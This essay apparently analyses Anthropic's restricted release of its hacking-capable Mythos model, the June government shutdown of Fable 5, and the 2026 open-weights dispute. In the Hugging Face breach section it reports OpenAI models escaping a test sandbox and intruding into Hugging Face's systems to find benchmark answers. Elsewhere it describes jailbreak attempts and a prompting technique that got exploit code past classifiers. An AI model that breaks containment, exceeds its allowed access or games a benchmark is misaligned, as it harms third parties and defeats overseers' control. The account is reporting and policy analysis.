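Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that would accept a connection. Another, in video software, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

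After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner didn't allow. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits worried them most when they tested the model at Anthropic. It could turn flaws into working exploits and join these into a complete attack. They gave this ability as a primary motive for the limited release.

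Anthropic also predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In June it estimated that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The argument for Glasswing therefore differs from the usual argument about misuse, because Anthropic expected that keeping its own model private would protect people only briefly, and it wanted defenders to use that time. For this to work, Mythos has to be well ahead of what attackers already have, and defenders have to repair the flaws they find.

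Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says in a footnote that the decision to restrict access "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's formal safety rules. The company also judged that the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It restricted the model at its own discretion, largely because of the risk of hacking. This let it respond to a danger its policy hadn't covered, but left outsiders with no written rule for judging when the restriction should end.

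### Who got access and what they found

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The company promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

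On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

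By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

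Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. By then Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, but it had entered only 2,736 in the ledger and marked 202 as fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

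Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own numbers. He also found them inconsistent, since Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained about the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Part of the explanation is innocent, because publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

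The ledger doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired in their own products, where they control the code and have paid staff. The partners probably gained much more from the head start than volunteers did. In April, Chmura (2026) had predicted a temporary advantage for well-resourced organisations in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

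Critics suspected that Mythos Preview wasn't much better than models anyone could buy. Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits.

In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI found that earlier comparisons had made the models look equal because some testers had used an early version of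 Mythos Preview and because both models were already close to the maximum score on several tests.

Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

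The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Chmura notes that Mythos was the first model to complete one of these simulations, a 32-step network takeover. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use.

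The evidence is therefore strongest for exploit writing, which Cheng and colleagues said concerned them most. It is weaker for finding flaws, although most of the striking examples in the April announcement were of this kind. Anthropic had a real reason for caution, but the number of flaws its model found was a poor measure of how far ahead the model was.

### Opening the model in stages

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to eventually give all its users access to models of this class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It took the main step towards this two months later.

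| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic offered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The general public |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| 21 August | Security scans run by Mythos 5 | Business customers, who see its findings but can't give it instructions |
| 6 October | A verification programme with three levels of access | Security professionals who apply and qualify |
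| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The main difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. When a Fable user asks about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, or is suspected of attempting distillation, the classifiers pass the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks, including traffic from businesses whose data it had promised not to store.

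Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. None succeeded, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought such tricks were probably impossible to rule out and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that they could be caught.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed, and a week later, on 9 June, it called them robust enough for a general release. It later explained that it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. But Anthropic had never said what result would count as good enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met its standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

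### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI had initially been more open. Neowin reported that in April, as Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, OpenAI gave thousands of developers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model adapted for defensive work. In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests, and limited it to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. The Decoder described the access as tiered. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its normal restrictions, while people who passed the identity and trustworthiness checks in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme got fewer refusals.

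OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only a more permissive version, whereas Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public, even for ordinary work such as writing software or analysing documents. Anthropic later adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI with Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that both companies now decided which defenders could have the best tools, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

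### Protecting the internet or protecting Anthropic

In April 2026, TechCrunch raised another, commercial explanation in the headline *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet — or Anthropic?* A model that seems too dangerous to sell attracts attention, limiting access to approved customers makes large-scale distillation by rivals much harder, and big companies that start with free usage may later pay for more. Axios also noted that selective access let the two developers make money from dangerous capabilities while they were considering going public.

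Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit this explanation well. It gave up two months of general sales of its best model, then sold Fable 5 to everyone at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A company that mainly wanted to keep the model exclusive wouldn't have done this so soon. Anthropic may have lost fewer sales than this suggests, though. In June it limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity, and a general release in April might have faced the same problem. In April, however, it didn't give capacity as a reason for restricting access.

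Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that caution over Mythos was justified but argues that Anthropic's safety decisions also help its business strikingly often. One example is the decision to store customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic promised not to train on this data, but it would be very valuable for training, and the article predicts that the company will eventually use it. The article also holds that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments. Even so, the commercial benefit may make the company less likely to notice when one is weak.

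Another restriction in Fable 5 served Anthropic's interests more obviously. At launch, the company secretly made the model less useful to people developing advanced language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it didn't want to speed up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and other developers were angry too. Anthropic soon began telling users when it restricted a request, but it kept the restriction. Because the restriction would hold back careful competitors as well as reckless ones, it protects Anthropic's lead whether or not it makes anyone safer.

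### The June shutdown

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

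Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

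Anthropic's main factual argument was that the trick added little marginal risk because it had unlocked only common abilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic had said about Mythos in April, because it wasn't claiming that everything Mythos could do was common. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reported that about 100 security leaders also asked the government to reverse the order, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders.

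The government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026), and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It promised officials earlier access to its future models for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

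If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the order nor the new classifier would have affected copies people had already downloaded. That was a good reason for people who thought the danger was real to want the model kept on Anthropic's servers, but also for foreign businesses that relied on Fable 5 to want weights of their own.

Andrew Ng took the second view. He argued that within two weeks Anthropic and the US government had both shown they could cut people off from frontier AI. He accepted limits on hacking and bioweapons but thought Anthropic had used safety as an excuse to hinder competitors when it restricted work on language models. He thought the government's action was inappropriate and an even greater show of power, but that Anthropic had invited it by advertising its model as so dangerous. He expected other countries and businesses to invest more in open-source alternatives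 that nobody could switch off. Ng's point about dependence holds even if every restriction was justified, because customers had little warning and no other copy of the model, but it doesn't establish that the weights would have been safe to publish.

### Whether staged access is a reason to withhold weights

OpenAI's staged plan for GPT-2 ended with publication of the full weights. Under its plan for Mythos, Anthropic admits more users or relaxes some filters at each step but keeps the weights on its servers throughout.

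Anthropic's condition for widening access also rules out publishing the weights. It opened the model to the public once it had better classifiers, but anyone with the weights could run the model without them. Anthropic considers Fable 5 safe enough for everyone to use, but without the classifiers it would be close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers safe only for vetted organisations. Staged access of this kind is a policy for using a model whose weights the developer has already decided to keep private because of the risk of misuse.

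In August, Anthropic's plan moved further from publication. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is greatest when users have direct access to a model and much lower when they receive only a finished product, such as a suggested repair. More organisations could benefit from Mythos 5, but the new ones had less control over it than the first partners did.

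Giving defenders a head start is a separate, temporary reason for withholding the weights. Publishing them in April would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. In June, Anthropic forecast that other developers would catch up and end that head start between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 is a test of that forecast. Anthropic has meanwhile replaced Mythos Preview three times, most recently with the model described on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. It has not said whether it would ever consider the original model's weights safe to publish.

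## The July 2026 open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of wanting such models banned to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July. Because he was openly answering critics, the date of his reply does little to support the reasons he gave. Better tests are whether he had given those reasons earlier and whether they explain what Anthropic does with its own weights.

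### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, which it did. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lead of closed American models, which people had put at six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), so few people could run the model at home, but any company with enough chips could.

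Officials in Washington had been discussing restrictions on Chinese models since the previous year. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* summarises reporting by Axios on several plans. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped these plans for fear of stifling innovation, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 strengthened the case for acting.

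One unnamed source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies had been asking officials every few months to ban open-source models. PPC Land names none of the laboratories, so the claim doesn't show that Anthropic was among them. It does help explain why developers of open models were suspicious. Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a more direct commercial grievance than its rivals had.

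### The signatories' case

In the letter, hosted on Microsoft's website, the signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the American military. They expect open models to save money in a similar way. A company could pay for a frontier model for very hard problems and run a small specialised one for everything else, which would matter a great deal once businesses use AI for billions of routine tasks. They also expect more competition among model developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms. Customers who fine-tune an open model would own the improvements.

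On safety, the signatories concede that after a release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Hassabis and OpenAI had cited this as a reason for caution, but the signatories reject a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

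The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", much as Kapoor and colleagues did. This position is open to Seger and colleagues' objection that the proof may come too late. The signatories don't say what ability would make a model too dangerous to publish. They don't discuss biological weapons, and their only specific example of misuse is hacking, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it.

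The signatories ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They don't ask any company to publish a model. They defend distillation as a common technique but accept narrow rules against unlawful copying.

### Who signed

Twenty-five companies and groups signed the letter on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that each would gain if Washington blocked Chinese open models. Many signatories would benefit if Washington allowed those models, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face have an interest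 in the spread of open AI.

OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. By the time Amodei replied, 77 organisations had signed, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Amazon was one of them, despite its stake in Anthropic. The State of AI pointed out that Amazon's cloud service sells open-weight models as well as Claude, so the company would lose from anything that narrowed its catalogue. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights.

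OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without changing how they treated their own models, because it is about what governments should allow. Huang had also written that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. OpenAI kept its flagship GPT models closed, and Google kept Gemini closed. Meta had signed on the first day, two weeks after it began selling API access to its own closed model.

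Their signatures are also weak evidence of what they believe. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Those models didn't change before OpenAI signed, but the three missing names had attracted a lot of attention. Altman had welcomed the letter before OpenAI signed it, though.

Anthropic, too, could have defended other developers' right to publish weights while keeping its own private. Amodei said in his reply that he disagreed with part of the letter, which is a better reason for not signing than any that OpenAI or Google gave for their delay.

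### What Amodei claimed

Anthropic published Amodei's reply, *Our position on open-weights models*, on the day Moonshot released K3's weights. His central statement is that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal.

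Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. Scott Alexander finds this ambiguous in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei doesn't directly address what should happen then.

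Amodei wants governments to test such models before release, but he doesn't say what should happen if one fails. If a failed model couldn't be released, the rule would ban that model, though not open models in general. In his summary, he denies seeking a ban on open-weight models "as a category", but that denial is compatible with banning the strongest ones.

He then describes two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. He says it does not matter whether such a model has open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

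His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He says open weights may increase these risks because the developer loses control of the model. The signatories had conceded the loss of control, so the two sides disagree about whether openness helps defenders enough to make up for it.

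Amodei rejects the claims that open weights "necessarily" make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access "necessarily" favours defenders. The signatories had been slightly more cautious, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But Amodei gives a good example of his concern, which is that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Unlike a software fix, which a company can send to every customer overnight, a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered.

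Alexander is less worried, partly because bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before vastly more effective, and thinks governments would react strongly to the first small attack. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small attack may not come first. Even if one does, a government reacting to it couldn't recall weights that were already public.

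### The three requests

Amodei proposes three policies in place of a ban.

| Request | His reason | Likely effect on developers of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling | China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips | Chinese developers would have less computing power |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | It brings Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier | Those relying on it would lose a cheap shortcut, whether or not they publish weights |
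| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release | Tests would show which models are dangerous in biology, hacking or alignment | Those near the frontier would need to pass, while less capable models would be exempt |

Only the third is directly about releasing models, and it would apply to Claude too. Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because it doesn't want terrorists to have biological weapons either. He also says that Anthropic and the company AE Studio had been researching "modular training", which might make open models safer.

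### Anthropic's own weights

All three requests concern rules for the whole industry. Amodei doesn't say in the main text why Anthropic publishes no weights, even for small or retired models. He attaches the five footnotes to sentences about his earlier essay, the impossibility of withdrawing weights, chip smuggling, the distillation problem and vaccine development. PPC Land describes two of them, and neither explains the company's decision about its own models. In one, he quotes the British government's AI Security Institute on how people can remove an open model's safeguards and pass on copies. In the other, he explains that Anthropic bans accounts used for large-scale distillation but often can't identify them until much of the copying is done.

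Amodei's comments on misuse imply a reason for withholding the weights of the strongest Claude models, though that reason doesn't extend to the weaker ones. He writes that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". But Anthropic seems to decide in advance, since it keeps every Claude model closed and apparently hasn't published a test of what an attacker could do with the weights of an old one. If a small Claude model passed such a test, its weights would be a public good by Amodei's definition.

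Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending the business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. But Amodei doesn't really defend that model in his reply, and he never mentions that Anthropic earns its money by selling access to weights nobody else has. He answered the narrower accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban. The critics also suspected that safety was a cover for business, and the most direct response would have been to explain why Anthropic withholds its own weights.

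### Whether Amodei had been consistent

Amodei writes that he has held these positions "consistently for many years". In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He recommended securing the supply of advanced chips and requiring safety tests before powerful models are released. Asked about open models, he said that a company hosting its model can monitor users and cut them off, but loses this control after an uncontrolled release. His request about distillation is newer, but his other two requests and his concern that released weights cannot be withdrawn go back at least three years, to a time when open models posed little threat to Anthropic's business.

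In a 2025 podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Amodei called open source a "red herring" in competition between AI companies. He said that when a rival released a model, he cared about whether it was good, not whether it was open, because someone still has to pay to run it. This is consistent with his later statement that open weights are irrelevant to a race with China. It fits less well with his warnings about misuse, for which openness matters a great deal. The two views are compatible, since the first concerns business and the second safety, but his emphasis changed with the question. His commercial argument has also become less convincing, since Amazon was selling K3 alongside Claude by September.

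Amodei had already set out both fears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that predates K3 and the letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* also presents the July reply as a restatement of his existing view.

Shao and Graylin (2026) wrote in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that Anthropic had "changed its tune" and now gave safety as its main concern instead of the theft of intellectual property. The 2023 testimony counts against this, since safety was already central to it. Amodei also still objected to copying in July 2026, when it was the subject of one of his three requests. He has been consistent about the danger of powerful open models, but that is a separate issue from why Anthropic keeps its weaker models closed.

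### The regulatory-capture charge

The accusation that Amodei wants rules that hurt competitors predates K3. In 2025 he argued in The New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* responded that Anthropic would face less competition if he got his way. After the July letter, David Sacks said Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source", The Next Web reported. The investor Bill Gurley thought Anthropic hadn't signed the letter because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy".

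Gurley is right about the conflict of interest, but the conflict doesn't show which motive was decisive. Mike Masnick made a more specific argument in Techdirt (2026). He asked why action against distillation would also be needed if dangerous models have to pass a safety test, since the test would catch a dangerous ability however the developer had obtained it. He concluded that the distillation request adds nothing to safety and serves only to hold back cheaper competitors.

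This overlooks Amodei's greater fear, that China could build a model with the help of distillation and keep it for its own army. Testing models before public release wouldn't prevent that, so someone who worries about it has a reason to oppose distillation as well. But that reason is geopolitical. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that Amodei really fears capability in the wrong state's hands, which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. Masnick is also right that the measure would protect Anthropic's sales, whatever its purpose.

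His other objection is that mandatory tests can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei addressed this on X in August, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", for instance by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. He wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models but address their particular risks. He also argued that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, since people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them.

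These exemptions would protect a university or a start-up with a modest model. They might not help a developer that wanted to give away a frontier model. Such a developer could be large enough to need testing but earn much less from its model than Anthropic earns from Claude. The tests would probably also be harder for an open model to pass, because its developer couldn't rely on filters and account bans. That burden would reflect a real difference in risk, so it wouldn't by itself be regulatory capture. Mishcon de Reya thought a capability threshold with exemptions was the right structure, but that AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone.

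Sacks replied that any agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and that long queues for approval would put the country behind China. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) defended regulation by comparing AI companies with restaurants. He conceded that big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but said that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules. The comparison works less well for frontier AI, where training costs already limit the field to a few companies and the added fixed cost of compliance could matter more.

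Both sides can cite Anthropic's objection in June to the government's restriction of Fable 5, which it opposed partly because other models offered the same capability. The Next Web noted that defenders of open weights make much the same argument, that a restriction takes a tool away from people who obey the law and leaves it with those who don't. It also suggested that Anthropic could reply that it wanted to keep selling a model it controls, not release one that anybody could copy and alter. That reply is reasonable, but the two arguments still partly overlap, because blocking another open release also achieves little if people can already download an equally capable model.

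Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company can consistently want a law that binds everyone and still refuse a voluntary test that its rivals might skip, but the refusal is awkward for a company that calls for mandatory testing.

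### The Hugging Face breach

Both sides of the argument over the letter could cite an incident that became public in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models found a flaw that let them out, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, to look for the benchmark's answers.

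Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reported that OpenAI identified the models the following week. Mishcon de Reya says OpenAI took about ten days to notice.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which they could run themselves. According to The Next Web, they used it to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which used the case as its main example. Its members argue that defenders need models they can inspect and adapt.

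The programmer antirez used the breach to argue that Amodei was wrong about where the danger lies. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, where staff test new models before anyone knows what they can do. He also worries more about leaks than about releases. A secret model is only a few terabytes of data, and one malicious employee with access could copy it. Developers of open models, by contrast, usually publish them after testing, when similarly capable closed models have already been available for some time. That was true of K3, but the lag behind closed models offers less reassurance as it shrinks to a few months.

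The breach also supports Amodei's worry about misuse. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals when they attacked Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to weaken its refusals too. OpenAI could respond because it still controlled its models. According to Kahn, it paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have changed its own tests but could not have controlled what other people did with their copies.

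The refusals that blocked Hugging Face result from how companies run closed models, and fixing them doesn't require publishing the weights. A host could give verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI already had a programme for this. But an organisation in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply, and a supplier can change its rules without notice. Mishcon de Reya, whose staff use both kinds of model, favours tiered access with real accountability. However, it says running open weights locally is for now the only reliable way to do some authorised security work.

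GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but still good enough for this investigation. Hugging Face didn't need the most capable model, only one that would do the work. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights than it first seems, and stronger evidence for having good open models some distance behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would handle attack code, which also makes it useful to attackers.

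## GLM-5.3 as a test of the misuse argument

In mid-August 2026, a few weeks after Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai normally publishes the weights of its flagship models, but this time it sold access through its own service and said the weights would follow about two weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Z.ai published the weights in late August.

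Most earlier arguments about misuse concerned models that couldn't do much harm or that nobody had released. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and its hacking abilities were close to those of a model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, so people could now compare predictions about misuse with what happened.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 without changing its architecture, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The company rewarded the model for finding flaws in software, a skill that defenders need. The model also became much better at building exploits, which Z.ai had not set out to achieve.

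Z.ai presented the launch as a service to defenders. It wrote on X that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 projects. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners.

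Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. He thought this case showed that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks. Wagner knows the field well but isn't a neutral judge, since Concordia AI co-wrote its risk framework for open weights with Z.ai.

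Anthropic had given much the same reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April, and had also given access to chosen partners first. But Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing the weights of their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai set one at the start. Z.ai's plan was closer to OpenAI's for GPT-2, but OpenAI released that model in stages over nine months and said that evidence of misuse could stop the last stage. Z.ai seems not to have said what result would have made it keep GLM-5.3's weights private.

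Two weeks may be long enough to improve a hosted service, but most of the protections Z.ai described work only on a hosted service. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is included in the weights, and downloaders can undo it. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after the release. The delay probably made Z.ai's own service safer but did little to make the downloadable version safer, although it also gave the partners two weeks to repair flaws.

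During the safety delay for GLM-5.3, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic later found that Flash could produce a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3 ...* (2026), an automated French summary of The Decoder's reporting. If so, a capable hacking model was available for download before the delay ended.

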